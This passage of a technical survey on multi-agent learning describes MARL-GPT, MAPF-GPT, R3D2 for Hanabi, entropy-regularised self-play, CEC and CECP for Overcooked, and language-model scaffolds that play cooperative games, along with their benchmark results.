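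The actor's loss combines copying with reward. With the weights that Nesterova and colleagues chose, the two parts add up to

−(1 + 0.1 A) log π(a | o)

where a is the expert's action and A is its advantage according to the critic. If A is zero, this is plain behaviour cloning. An expert action with an advantage of 2 counts 1.2 times as much as an average one, and an action with an advantage of −2 counts 0.8 times as much. The actor is therefore mostly an imitator that pays somewhat more attention to the expert's better moves.

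Each game also has its own set of actions. MARL-GPT uses the same 20 output slots for every game, and a mask sets the probability of unavailable actions to zero. The same slot can stand for unrelated actions in StarCraft and football. The network has 7 million parameters, which is tiny compared with language models, and took 161 hours to train on eight H100 graphics processors.

### Scores on the games it practised

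In StarCraft, MARL-GPT played as well as the expert agents it had copied. With five units a side, it won 89% of battles as the Protoss race, 93% as Terran and 74% as Zerg, while the experts won 87%, 91% and 72%. It also stayed close to the experts when outnumbered five to six. But the experts were not especially strong. As Zerg, they won only 48% of the outnumbered battles, and MARL-GPT won 46%.

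The model won 98% of full 11-a-side football matches against both the easy and the medium opponent, almost the same as its experts. Against the hard opponent it won 68%, while the expert won 94%. The results for two of the shorter drills are uncertain because the paper's comparisons give different figures. The main comparison gives 43% for corner kicks and 89% for counterattacks, and another gives 83% and 49%.

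Nesterova and colleagues also compared MARL-GPT with five other methods that learn from recordings, each trained on one game at a time. None of the five won more than 43% of full football matches against any opponent, and on random pathfinding maps the best of them reached goals less than a quarter as often as MARL-GPT. But these methods received the raw numbers without the four added vectors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the network or of joint training. In a shorter experiment, removing the vectors from MARL-GPT reduced its throughput in mazes from 0.75 to 0.56 goals per step and its win rate in one outnumbered StarCraft battle from 53% to 41%. The reduced maze throughput is still four times that of the best other method, so the vectors account for only part of the gap.

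MARL-GPT did worst relative to its expert in pathfinding, the only game where Nesterova and colleagues report that plain copying did better. The table shows the total number of goals the agents reached per time step. Each agent receives a new goal as soon as it reaches its current one.

| Map | RHCR planner | MAPF-GPT | MARL-GPT, copying only | MARL-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.16 | 1.50 | 1.46 | 1.16 |
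| Mazes | 1.55 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Warehouse (unseen) | 2.35 | 1.27 | 1.47 | 1.02 |
| City maps (unseen) | 3.48 | 2.99 | 2.71 | 2.72 |

The reward may be the cause. Nesterova and colleagues gave an agent 1 for each step towards its goal and 0 for anything else. An agent earns nothing for backing out of a corridor to let a teammate through, although the planner makes such moves when they help the team. If the critic learns from this reward, it will undervalue the moves that make pathfinding cooperative. Plain copying avoids this problem because it doesn't use the reward.

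### Copying a planner at scale

*MAPF-GPT* (Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues, 2024), the other model in the table, shows how far a model can get in a single game by copying alone. The researchers generated 12,500 small maps and 3.75 million pathfinding problems with 16, 24 or 32 agents. A planner called LaCAM had ten seconds to solve each problem with full knowledge of the map. The researchers then reconstructed what each agent would have seen at each step and paired it with the planner's move. Almost 40% of the moves were waits, often by agents that had reached their goals before others finished, so the researchers discarded 80% of the waits at goals, which left a billion pairs.

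Each observation has 256 tokens. The first 121 describe the 11 × 11 cells around the agent, and another 130 describe up to 13 agents, using ten tokens per agent for its position, goal, last five moves and next move along a shortest path. The rest are padding. The network assigns probabilities to five actions (a step in one of four directions or a wait) and samples one instead of always taking the most likely. Nesterova and colleagues found that sampling also worked best for MARL-GPT in pathfinding, where several moves often have nearly the same probability and some randomness helps agents get out of conflicts.

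MAPF-GPT trained on maps no larger than 21 × 21 cells. The version with 6 million parameters still solved 94% of problems on a 33 × 46 warehouse map with up to 192 agents, and 82% on 64 × 64 city maps with up to 256. The input makes this easier because it includes each nearby cell's distance to the agent's goal, which already takes every wall on the map into account. The network therefore doesn't have to find a route and mainly has to learn how to get past other agents. When Andreychuk and colleagues trained a version without these distances, its success rate fell to 12% in the warehouse and 10% on the city maps.

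Small puzzles give a better idea of how well the agents cooperate, because on 5 × 5 maps with narrow corridors, one agent often has to wait in an alcove while another passes. The largest version of MAPF-GPT, with 85 million parameters, solved 99% of the four-agent puzzles, and LaCAM solved all of them. But MAPF-GPT's agents needed 66 steps in total on average, twice as many as LaCAM's 33.

A copied policy also tends to go wrong in situations its expert never gets into. The planner rarely causes a traffic jam, so its recordings contain little about how to resolve one. A policy that makes a small mistake can end up in a jam with no relevant examples to draw on. Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning*, looked for such moments and trained on them:

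1. The current policy plays a new problem.
2. At regular checkpoints, a fast planner estimates how many steps the agents still need in total.
3. If the estimate jumps, the policy has probably made a mistake. With estimates of 300, 280, 340 and 320 steps, the trouble starts after the second checkpoint.
4. A slower and more accurate planner solves the problem from the checkpoint before the jump.
5. The policy trains on the first part of that solution, mixed with the original recordings so that it doesn't forget them.

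With this extra training, a network of 2 million parameters performed as well as the original with 85 million. A simpler method, in which the planner corrected the policy's action in every situation it met, had brought no improvement. In this game, at least, choosing the training examples well made up for the smaller network.

Communication can also make up for a model's small size. Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, added four rounds of messages between neighbours to a network of 3 million parameters. The network solved at least as many problems as the 85-million-parameter MAPF-GPT on every type of map. But training it took roughly 900 hours on one H100, only slightly less than the larger model's 970 or so.

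Other researchers got much less from copying alone. *Work Smarter Not Harder* (2024) reports unimpressive results from 700,000 examples with hundreds of agents each. A simple network that trained in minutes did far better once a separate procedure called a collision shield replaced any moves that would have made agents collide. The shield centrally combines the agents' preferences into a safe set of moves. A shield can change how methods rank. Vyaltsev and colleagues found that with one, the large MAPF-GPT had the highest success rate on random maps, ahead of their own model. A pathfinding score therefore reflects the learned policy alone only if no shield was used.

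### New tasks in a familiar game

MARL-GPT did about as well overall on two unseen pathfinding maps as on the types of map it had trained on. It reached 43% of the planner's throughput in the warehouse and 78% on the city maps, compared with 54% and 62% on the familiar types. In StarCraft, the results depended heavily on how the test battles differed from the training battles. Nesterova and colleagues trained several versions on battles with five agents, for a shorter time than the main model, and then tested them on larger teams. The table gives win rates, with an asterisk where the version had trained on that battle.

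| Battle | Five-agent training | Same, without the copying loss | With one 10-agent task added | After fine-tuning on 10-agent battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran, 10 against 10 | 0% | 47% | 83%* | 88%* |
| Protoss, 10 against 10 | 0% | 8% | 61% | 81%* |
| Zerg, 10 against 10 | 1% | 28% | 22% | 43%* |
| Terran, 7 against 7 | 16% | 60% | 86% | 88% |

The zeros are partly due to how attacks are encoded, so they don't necessarily show a complete failure of teamwork. StarCraft has a separate numbered attack action for each enemy. In training, no battle had more than six enemies, so the network never learned to use the actions for attacking enemies seven to ten. Nesterova and colleagues watched the games and found that agents often failed to attack the last enemies left. A different encoding might have prevented some of these losses without new training data.

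Adding a single task with larger teams to the training set made a big difference. After training that included Terran battles of ten against ten, the network won 61% of ten-against-ten battles as Protoss, although it had seen Protoss only in small teams. Fine-tuning was also quick, taking 9 million examples and 2,000 training steps to raise the Terran win rate from 0% to 88%. The network kept its earlier skills when its old tasks were mixed into the fine-tuning data.

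The effect of the copying loss is harder to interpret. Without it, the network did better with larger teams but worse on battles it had practised (80% instead of 88% as Terran with five a side, for example). In pathfinding, copying alone gave the better result on the unseen warehouse map. The quality of the reward could explain the difference, because winning a battle is the actual aim in StarCraft, while a step towards the goal is only a rough guide to good pathfinding.

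Nesterova and colleagues also left the Terran race out of training entirely. The network then won 44% of Terran battles with five a side, struggling mainly when healing units took part, which neither of the other races had. This result may not show that training on several games and races produces general skills, because Terran and Zerg seem to call for similar tactics, and that similarity alone could account for the 44%. In a simpler experiment in the same paper, separate networks trained on just one battle each, with 2% of the recordings. The network that had seen only Zerg battles won 47% as Terran, while the one that had seen only Protoss battles won 1%.

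Researchers who work only on StarCraft have found a similar pattern. In *STAIRS-Former*, Jeon, Cho and Sung (2026) trained a transformer on recordings of three battles between marines, with three a side, five against six, and nine against ten. They followed the usual set-up of training on three battles and testing on the rest, as did *Learning Generalizable Skills from Offline Multi-Task Data for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2025). When trained on expert recordings, the network won 99% of unseen battles with 12 a side and 88% with ten against eleven. It won 6% with ten against twelve and less than 1% with 13 against 15. The network could handle larger teams, but it rarely won when outnumbered by two marines, a gap larger than any in its training battles.

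Jeon and colleagues improved on earlier networks by changing what the transformer attends to. The previous best method spread its attention almost evenly over allies, enemies and its memory of past steps. Their network has more layers for relating units to one another and two memories, one that updates at every step and one that updates less often. They also hide random units during training so that the network learns to handle varying numbers of them. Averaged over three sets of battles and four quality levels of recorded data, it won 64% of unseen battles, against 55% for the previous best. On the more varied SMACv2, it won only about 30% of unseen battles and hardly more on the tasks it had trained on, so the main problem there was learning the tasks at all.

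### More tasks or more data

The choice of training tasks may matter more than the number of recordings if one extra task can raise a score from 0% to 61%. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly in four environments: a robot warehouse, a foraging game, a puzzle about connecting points on a grid, and a simplified version of StarCraft. Its networks choose actions one agent after another, like the Multi-Agent Transformer, so they need the same central control. Each network trained on one to ten tasks from one environment and then played other tasks from the same environment.

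Scores on the unseen tasks rose in all four environments as training tasks were added. Averaged over three training methods, the best networks trained on several tasks outscored those trained on one by a factor of 5.4 in the warehouse, 3.2 in the StarCraft game, 2.9 in the connection puzzle and 1.3 in foraging. A low starting score can make such a ratio large, so the warehouse result does not mean that the robots had become good at unfamiliar layouts. As the number of training layouts grew, the network got worse at those layouts but kept improving on new ones.

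In the warehouse, more recordings of the same tasks raised scores on the training tasks, but scores on new tasks levelled off. Larger networks improved scores on both training and new tasks, at least up to about 6 million parameters. Earlier work on a single task had found that the smallest of these network widths worked best, so the extra capacity seems to help only when there are enough different tasks to learn. *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025) describes a related problem with an older method, which is designed to extract reusable skills from the recordings but does not produce useful ones when the training tasks are small.

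Hidaoui and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer variety. Let d be the distance between a new task and the most similar training task, measured by how much their rewards and transitions differ. Let ε be the most the network falls short of the best possible return on any training task, and let L be the most that any policy's return can change per unit of distance. Then

shortfall on the new task ≤ ε + 2Ld

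The factor of 2 appears because the argument switches between the two tasks twice. The best policy for the new task would lose at most Ld if it played the nearest training task instead. The network is within ε of the best possible return on that training task, and it loses at most another Ld when it moves to the new task. If ε is 5 points and Ld is 10, the shortfall is at most 25. More recordings can reduce only ε, while adding a training task closer to the test task, with an Ld of 4, lowers the limit to 13.

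In practice nobody can compute this distance for a realistic game, so Hidaoui and colleagues estimated it from simple features such as the number of agents. The theory also assumes that returns change smoothly from task to task, which they acknowledge may fail when the structure changes abruptly. The marines who won with ten against eleven but lost with ten against twelve may be an example, since adding just one enemy can make a winning tactic fail.

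Hidaoui and colleagues' results also help explain when to copy recorded play and when to use rewards. They recorded agents at regular intervals during training, so most of their data included poor early play. On this mixed data, methods that used the reward transferred better than behaviour cloning, which copies mistakes along with good moves. In the foraging game, where agents had learned quickly and most recordings showed expert play, one of the reward-based methods got worse as the number of tasks grew. Pathfinding fits this pattern, since a strong planner supplied every example and copying worked better.

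### How far "foundation model" applies

Nesterova and colleagues call MARL-GPT a foundation model, meaning a large network with broad training that others can adapt to many uses. Some of the evidence supports the label. One set of weights plays three very different games, and the model learned new StarCraft battles after brief fine-tuning. It also improved faster through practice than a new network did on simple football drills that it had not seen before.

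The parts that connect it to each game are less general. Someone has to specify by hand which numbers in an observation belong to which agent, team, property and time step, and write the action mask. The design doesn't give the network any information about what an opponent in football has in common with an enemy in StarCraft, or about which actions in different games have a similar purpose. Nesterova and colleagues give both as reasons why transfer between games remains limited. The method also requires structured numbers, so it would need a new way of encoding camera images to use them.

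More importantly, the MARL-GPT paper doesn't test the network on a fourth game, with or without fine-tuning, or report how well it does when trained on only one of the three. The network may therefore have learned three separate sets of skills that share 7 million parameters, with football contributing nothing to StarCraft. Hidaoui and colleagues also leave transfer between environments to future work, and their theory doesn't apply here because it assumes that all tasks share one set of states and actions.

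A direct test of transfer would be to train a network on two of the games, fine-tune it on the third, and compare it with a new network given the same amount of training on the third game. If the pre-trained network learned faster, some of what it learned about teamwork would have carried over. The Multi-Agent Transformer showed this kind of transfer between StarCraft battles in 2022, but no comparable result exists for MARL-GPT between games.

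## Training a policy for new layouts, team sizes and partners

MARL-GPT did poorly in larger StarCraft battles partly because it had never been trained to attack enemies seven to ten, and adding one ten-agent task to its training helped a great deal. Describing actions so that attacking a tenth enemy looks much like attacking a third might also help. Researchers have taken both approaches further in other games. R3D2, an agent for Hanabi, changes how the game is represented, while Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), a training method for Overcooked, changes what the agent is trained on.

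### Hanabi in words

Each position in Hanabi's standard bit string has a set meaning, such as "the teammate's second card is blue", and many of these meanings change when a third player joins. The number of possible actions also grows, from 20 with two players (five cards to play, five to discard and ten clues) to 48 with five players. Hands shrink to four cards, but each of the ten clues can go to any of four teammates. A network with 20 outputs cannot give most of those clues.

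Sudhakar and colleagues gave R3D2 a short text instead. The text lists the clue tokens and lives, the stacks, the other players' cards and what the player knows about its own hand. The actions are also text. For example, "reveal blue 2" means pointing out the blue cards to player 2.

One part of the network turns the observation into a vector f(s), known as an embedding, and another part turns each action into a vector g(a). In the design that R3D2 builds on, the expected return of an action is

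Q(s, a) = f(s)ᵀg(a)

which means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Suppose f(s) is (2, 1). If "play card 1" has the embedding (3, −1), its value is 6 − 1 = 5. If "reveal blue 2" has the embedding (1, 2), its value is 4. In a larger game, the network may meet "reveal blue 5" for the first time. The wording is almost the same, so the embedding might be (1, 1.8), which gives a value of 3.8. The network can therefore make a reasonable guess about an action it has never tried, and the list of actions can be any length.

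In R3D2 itself, both parts start with two layers of TinyBERT, a small pre-trained language model, followed by a memory of earlier turns. The network multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and processes the products further instead of summing them. The drawback is that the network has to process each available action separately.

R3D2 learns by self-play, without expert recordings, and moves its value estimates towards the same kind of target as MARL-GPT's critic. To train a single agent for all team sizes, Sudhakar and colleagues ran games with two, three, four and five players in parallel and stored them in a shared memory. They padded the text with zeros so that every record had the same length. The generalist agent had the same training budget as an agent trained on only one team size.

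Starting from pre-trained weights made learning faster, but the language model still had to keep learning during play. Imitation was much less effective than self-play. BERT models, which are larger than TinyBERT, averaged only about 10 of 25 points after training on an expert's moves. The off-the-shelf language model o3-mini, from early 2025, reached 12.

### R3D2 with other partners and team sizes

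The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi, calculated from Sudhakar and colleagues' results for three training runs of each method. Off-belief learning trains agents to interpret a partner's past moves as if a fixed policy had chosen them, which discourages private codes.

| Method | With itself | With another run of the same method | With ordinary self-play agents | With off-belief agents |
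|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play, bit string | 23.7 | 15.8 | (same method) | 3.6 |
| Other-play, bit string | 23.3 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning, bit string | 24.2 | 24.1 | 3.6 | (same method) |
| R3D2, two-player training | 23.7 | 23.7 | 6.5 | 10.8 |
| R3D2, training with two to five players | 21.2 | 20.7 | 6.9 | 9.3 |

R3D2 agents lose no points when paired with agents from other R3D2 training runs, while agents trained by ordinary self-play lose about eight. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that this is because swapping two colours changes only a few words of the text, so the network treats equivalent situations alike. But every run also started from the same pre-trained TinyBERT, which could have led them all to the same conventions. Cross-play between agents with different random starting weights would help to distinguish these explanations. They trained an agent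 from random weights, but used it to compare learning speed.

R3D2 does much worse with agents trained by other methods. Sudhakar and colleagues describe it as able to collaborate with agents that can't collaborate with one another, and it does score higher with off-belief agents than the other two methods do. But 10.8 points out of 25 is a poor result for agents that each score about 24 with their own kind. R3D2 seems to have largely solved coordination between its own training runs, but not coordination with unfamiliar partners in general.

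Coordination is harder in larger teams. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that R3D2 scores 20 or more in self-play with two to four players and about 18 with five. In cross-play, it scores more than 20 with two players and roughly 15 with five. Some of the cross-play drop comes from the test itself, since a five-player team can contain more players who have never played together.

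To test transfer between team sizes, Sudhakar and colleagues replaced some members of a team with agents trained with a different number of players. R3D2 agents could still play reasonably well together, and those trained in larger games were generally more capable than those trained in smaller ones. The generalist was the better partner in five-player games, while the specialists were better in two-player games. Every mixed team kept at least one agent trained for that team size, so these results don't show how well a team of five agents trained only in two-player games would play.

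Sudhakar and colleagues also trained an agent that read the same text but chose from a fixed list of actions. In two-player cross-play, it did better than the bit-string agent but worse than R3D2. It also transferred less well between team sizes, especially from larger teams to smaller ones. So text observations help, but some of the improvement comes from how R3D2 evaluates actions.

All of this evidence comes from Hanabi, played with one set of rules. The same network could take a description of another card game as input, but nobody has shown that training on Hanabi would help it play one. Games with continuous movement or camera images would need a different encoding.

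### Self-play with more randomness

Separate training runs can also become compatible without text. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) got a similar result by changing one setting in ordinary self-play. Training usually includes a small bonus for entropy, which measures how random an agent's choices are, so that the agent keeps exploring. They made this bonus much larger.

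In one of their examples, two players each choose A, B or C. They score 2 if both choose A or both choose B, -2 if one chooses A and the other B, and 1 if either chooses C. Self-play agents settle on A or B. If half the training runs choose each, their average cross-play score is 0. A large enough entropy bonus keeps agents from settling on A or B early in training. When a partner is equally likely to play either, C is the better reply, so it becomes every agent's most likely choice. After training, the researchers have each agent always take its most likely action, so all the agents choose C and score 1 with any partner from another run.

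Forkel and colleagues proved that, for any Dec-POMDP, a large enough entropy bonus makes every run of an idealised form of training end with the same policy. Like other-play, this policy treats interchangeable options alike, but the researchers don't have to list those options beforehand. In Hanabi, an entropy coefficient of 0.05 was enough for almost perfect cross-play between runs, better than earlier methods designed for that purpose.

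Policies can be compatible and still perform poorly. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the bonus needed to make all the training runs compatible left them with a very poor policy.

### Varying the partner or the kitchen

Population-based training deals with conventions more directly, by having an agent practise with many different partners. In fictitious co-play, a widely used version, researchers train several self-play agents from different random starting points. They save copies from early, middle and late in training, so the population includes beginners as well as experts. A new agent then learns to play well with all of them. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), for example, uses a population of 16 partners with varied styles and skills for training and a separate population for testing.

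Let S(π₁, π₂, m) be the expected score when two policies play together on task m. Population-based training keeps the task fixed and maximises the average score over a population P of partners:

J(π) = E[S(πᵢ, π, m)], with πᵢ drawn from P

CEC, which Jha and colleagues introduced, has the agent play with a copy of itself and draws a new task each time from a large set M:

J(π) = E[S(π, π, m)], with m drawn from M

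CEC needs only one agent, while population-based training on a single kitchen needs a new population for every kitchen. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, add that good populations are hard to design and that using them soon takes too much compute with large models. Instead of using a population, they train each agent to be cautious about what its partner might do.

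In the game with A, B and C, suppose the partner plays A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Choosing A then earns 1.6 on average. Qu and colleagues' objective scores each action against a partner who deviates from these odds in the most harmful way, with a penalty for larger deviations. At a moderate level of caution (τ = 1 in their formula), A scores only 0.15, so the agent prefers C, which always earns 1. In their experiments, cautious agents cooperated more reliably with new partners than ordinary self-play agents did, although caution lowered performance in some games.

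The clearest comparison between varied partners and varied tasks comes from Jha and colleagues' Dual Destination game, in which two agents have to stand on different green squares of a small grid. Each step costs 1 point, and each step with both agents in place earns 3. The best possible pair gets into place in three steps and then gains a net 2 points on each of the remaining 97, scoring 191 out of 200, or 0.955. CEC agents from different runs scored 0.931 on a grid left out of their training and 0.966 on 100 other new grids.

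When each agent could see only the 3 × 3 cells around it, CEC scored 0.74, fictitious co-play 0.61 and ordinary self-play 0.03. A harder version added a second pair of squares in another colour, which gave the agents four good ways to coordinate instead of two. CEC's score fell to 0.40, still ahead of fictitious co-play's 0.25. Training on varied grids evidently doesn't remove all the difficulty of choosing between equally good plans.

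### Cross-play in new kitchens

In the original Overcooked test game, which *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points. Most studies use the same five kitchens. Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ others:

1. It picks one of the five kitchens and removes everything except the walls.
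2. It places an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving point where the cooks can reach them, then adds a second set on the remaining walls.
3. It places the cooks at random. If a wall divides the kitchen, they start on opposite sides.
4. It turns some kitchens by 90 degrees.
5. It discards any kitchen whose equipment is in the same places as in a test kitchen.

A CEC agent trains for 3 billion steps. The software can run up to 10 million steps a minute on one graphics processor, so training could take as little as five hours.

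Jha and colleagues compared CEC with ordinary self-play, fictitious co-play and E3T, a method that makes the training partner partly random and learns to predict its actions. These three methods trained separately on each of the five standard kitchens. CEC had not trained on any of them but had the highest average cross-play score, 130.5 points. Another 100 million steps of training in the test kitchen raised its score further.

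The gap was much larger in 100 newly generated kitchens. Agents trained with fictitious co-play or E3T scored zero in all of them, apparently because they had learned movements that suited one kitchen, such as walking to a particular cell and using whatever was there. CEC agents that had practised further in one kitchen still scored 41.7, but they scored lower than CEC agents without the extra practice because specialising had reduced their general skill.

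The new kitchens were fairly similar to the training kitchens. The generator takes its walls from the five standard kitchens, so only the positions of the equipment and the cooks were new. The recipe, the reward and the number of cooks also stayed the same.

The comparison may also underestimate self-play. Jha and colleagues used an entropy coefficient of 0.005 for self-play, while Forkel and colleagues found that cross-play in Overcooked could keep improving up to a coefficient of 0.50. A self-play agent with a higher coefficient might have come closer to CEC in the five standard kitchens, but there is less reason to expect that it would have performed well in the 100 new ones.

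*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) selects training kitchens from a set of 6,000 based on the agent's score in each, rather than at random. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) tests its method in kitchens with two and three agents, whereas Jha and colleagues did not study changes in team size.

### Scores and ratings from human partners

Jha and colleagues also had 80 people play with the agents, 40 in each of two kitchens. CEC scored higher with people than fictitious co-play did, but lower than E3T. E3T had trained in the test kitchens, which could explain part of its advantage but not all of it, because the CEC agents with extra practice in those kitchens also scored below E3T.

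Participants ranked the methods in a different order when they rated them on seven questions about qualities such as adaptability, consistency and frustration. They preferred the two kinds of CEC agent, and the researchers report that the version with extra practice had a statistically significant advantage over E3T. The seven answers were closely related, so they are better read as one general impression than as seven separate findings.

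CEC agents also bumped into people less often than the other agents did. Jha and colleagues think that CEC adapts to its partner and gets out of the way, even when the partner's plan is poor. This would make it pleasant to work with but lower its score, so which method is better depends on whether the score or the partner's experience matters more.

### Varying partners and kitchens together

The first attempt to combine the two kinds of variety failed. When Jha and colleagues trained CEC with E3T's partly random partners, the average score in the five standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. The combined agent had reached only half of CEC's reward in the same amount of training, and the researchers suspect it needed a larger network and more training.

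Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, successfully combined the two kinds of diversity using Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). They first train a population of CEC agents, then train a new agent with these partners across many kitchens. The new agent also has to predict the next state of the game. Whether a pot will contain another onion depends on what the partner does, so good predictions require some model of the partner. Cross-play scores were clearly lower without this prediction task.

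Zhang and colleagues also found a case where varied environments alone were not enough. In their foraging game, two agents earn a reward only if they go to the same one of two goals. CEC agents coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. With both new partners and new positions, they scored about half as much as CECP. Practice with a partner who prefers the southern goal would discourage a rule such as "meet at the goal further north", but practice on more grids would not, because the rule works on every grid.

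In Overcooked, CECP also had higher cross-play scores than CEC in both the five standard kitchens and 100 new ones. In a study with 73 people, it scored higher than CEC and four population-based or partner-adaptation methods, and participants rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. The study did not include E3T, which had scored higher than CEC with people in the earlier study, so it doesn't establish whether CECP would score higher than E3T.

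CECP's better results may not come from having more varied partners. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the members of each population acted in the same situation. Averaged over the five standard kitchens, CECP's population scored 0.30, about the same as fictitious co-play's 0.31. The population from CoMeDi, which deliberately trains partners with incompatible habits, scored 0.43, but CoMeDi's agents did worse than CECP's. CECP's partners had practised in many kitchens, and the new agent had learned to predict their actions. Either of these could matter more than how much the partners differed.

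The new agent also learned to recognise how skilled its partner was. A simple classifier trained on the agent's internal activity could predict better than chance whether the partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and its accuracy improved as the game went on. The agent adjusted its play to the partner's skill. In one situation, a pot on the right needed two more onions and a pot at the top needed one. With a skilled partner, the agent put its onion in the nearer pot on the right, apparently relying on the partner to bring the last one. With a beginner, it tended to go to the top pot and complete a soup itself.

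CECP takes more training than CEC because it also trains a population of six partners. If each partner trains for 3 billion steps, as the new agent does, the total is 21 billion steps, seven times as many as CEC. Jha and colleagues' CEC agents were still improving when their training ended at 3 billion steps, so some of CECP's advantage might disappear if CEC trained for as long. The foraging result is harder to explain by the difference in training, since more practice with a copy of itself would give an agent no reason to give up a convention that already works.

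## Using a ready-made language model as a player

CEC agents trained for 3 billion steps before they could cooperate with an unfamiliar partner in an unfamiliar kitchen. A ready-made language model can attempt this without practising the game, because it can take a description of the kitchen as input and has already learned from its training text what a pot is for. However, it has to process a long prompt before every action, which makes play slow and expensive. What it has learned about cooking may also not be enough for it to coordinate with a partner, for example by choosing when to leave them the last onion.

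### One turn of a text agent

A language model only turns text into text, so a program around it has to describe the game, pass on messages, store notes and carry out the chosen action. This program and its prompts make up the scaffold. In ALEM, the survival world where agents gather, craft and fight, Tessera and colleagues gave three copies of one model the roles of forager, miner and warrior. The scaffold goes through these steps for each agent on every turn:

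1. It writes out the agent's role, the rules, the crafting recipes, the achievements that earn reward and the required form of the reply.
2. It adds the agent's last eight observations and actions, with the notes and teammates' messages from those turns.
3. It describes the present situation. In one example, the forager has an empty inventory and stands next to a construction site. The text states that two agents must build there simultaneously and that one agent alone will fail. It also gives the positions and health of the warrior and the miner, who are both nearby.
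4. It lists the legal actions, such as moving, resting or asking teammates for wood. Building is not on the forager's list, presumably because it has no materials yet.
5. The model reasons and then names exactly one action. It can add a message of up to 400 characters to its teammates and a private note of up to 1,000. The whole reply, including the reasoning, must fit into 8,192 tokens.
6. The scaffold extracts the action and checks it against the list. If it finds no legal action, it sends an error message and asks again. After a set number of failures, the agent does nothing that turn.

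The world advances one step once all three agents have chosen their actions. Each turn starts with a new prompt, so an agent loses any fact from more than eight turns ago unless it keeps copying that fact into its notes.

Of the 13 models that Tessera and colleagues tested, 11 followed the format well enough to produce a usable action at least 98% of the time. Qwen3.6 35B did so between 70% and 90% of the time, depending on the difficulty, and Gemma 4 26B only about 62%. Losing a turn to an unusable reply is especially harmful when a teammate is waiting to act at the same moment. Gemma 4 26B still earned the second-highest coordination score of any language model on the hardest setting, so it might have done better if more of its replies had been usable.

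Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 models on Hanabi and found that some occasionally named an impossible move or broke the output format. Hanabi has no idle move to substitute for an invalid reply, so they recommend asking repeatedly until a valid one arrives and, if that fails, replaying the recorded moves and resuming from there.

A legality check doesn't prevent bad moves that the rules allow. In one Hanabi game, a model played a green 5 when the green stack was at 2, reasoning that this would raise the score by three, although the prompt had explained that stacks grow one card at a time. The software accepts such a move as legal, and the team loses a life.

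### What to leave to the model

The designer of a scaffold decides how much of the work to leave to the model. A game engine can keep a perfect record of past clues and print the conclusions drawn from them in every prompt, or the model can keep its own record. Giving the model the full history would avoid this choice, but the prompts would grow with every turn. Ramesh and colleagues found this infeasible in Hanabi games of more than 30 turns because the history no longer fit in the models' input.

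Another choice is how large an action should be. In the Overcooked scaffold from *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023), the model picks an action such as "pick up onion", and a program works out the individual steps to the onion pile. This saves many calls to the model, but the score no longer reflects whether the model could find its own way around the kitchen.

These calls take a lot of money and computing time. On ALEM's hardest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro's ten episodes contain 34,080 agent turns, or about 3,400 per episode. API fees limited Tessera and colleagues to ten episodes per difficulty for Gemini and GPT-5.4, while the open models played 20. For an open model, 20 episodes took 10 to 30 hours on three A100 processors, or 1.5 to 4.5 processor-hours per episode. A MARL team can train for a billion steps in under two days on one processor of a different type. Roughly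 10 to 30 episodes with a language model therefore use as many processor-hours as the whole training run, and the trained network needs much less computation to run afterwards.

A Hanabi game usually takes at least 60 turns. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model with 4 billion parameters on the game and counted the tokens it used. With five players and an engine that tracked the clues, the model read about 2,800 tokens and wrote about 5,000 per turn, or about 470,000 over 60 turns. When the model had to track the clues itself, the total rose to about 740,000.

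### LLM-Coordination, an early benchmark

Agashe and colleagues tested models such as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo in Hanabi, Overcooked and two chase games set in a maze of rooms. In Collab Capture, two agents try to corner an opponent. In Collab Escape, they try to repair two generators while an opponent hunts them, and they win if either escapes.

GPT-4-turbo beat agents trained by self-play and by population-based training in three of the five standard Overcooked kitchens. In Counter Circuit it scored 160 points, compared with 122 and 140 for the trained agents, but in Cramped Room it scored 173, compared with their 199 and 217. The scaffold chose each step of GPT-4-turbo's route, while the trained agents had to choose their own, so the comparison favours the language model. GPT-3.5-turbo had the same help but never scored more than 67.

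Hanabi was harder for the language models because a player has to consider what its partner knows and intends. The researchers therefore added two stages to their agent for this game. Before choosing an action, the model interpreted its partner's latest one, and after choosing, it checked that the choice would not be a fatal mistake. They also tried the interpretation stage in Collab Escape, where GPT-4-turbo's success rate was 0.83 with it and 0.50 without. Each rate comes from only six trials, three in each of two scenarios, so the difference is five escapes versus three, which is too small to settle whether the stage helps.

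The benchmark also includes 198 multiple-choice questions about 66 game situations. Each situation has one question about the surroundings, one about what the partner intends or needs, and one about the best next action. The models did best on the surroundings and worst on the next action, where some did worse than random guessing. GPT-4-turbo scored well above the others on all three types of question.

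### Three scaffolds for Hanabi

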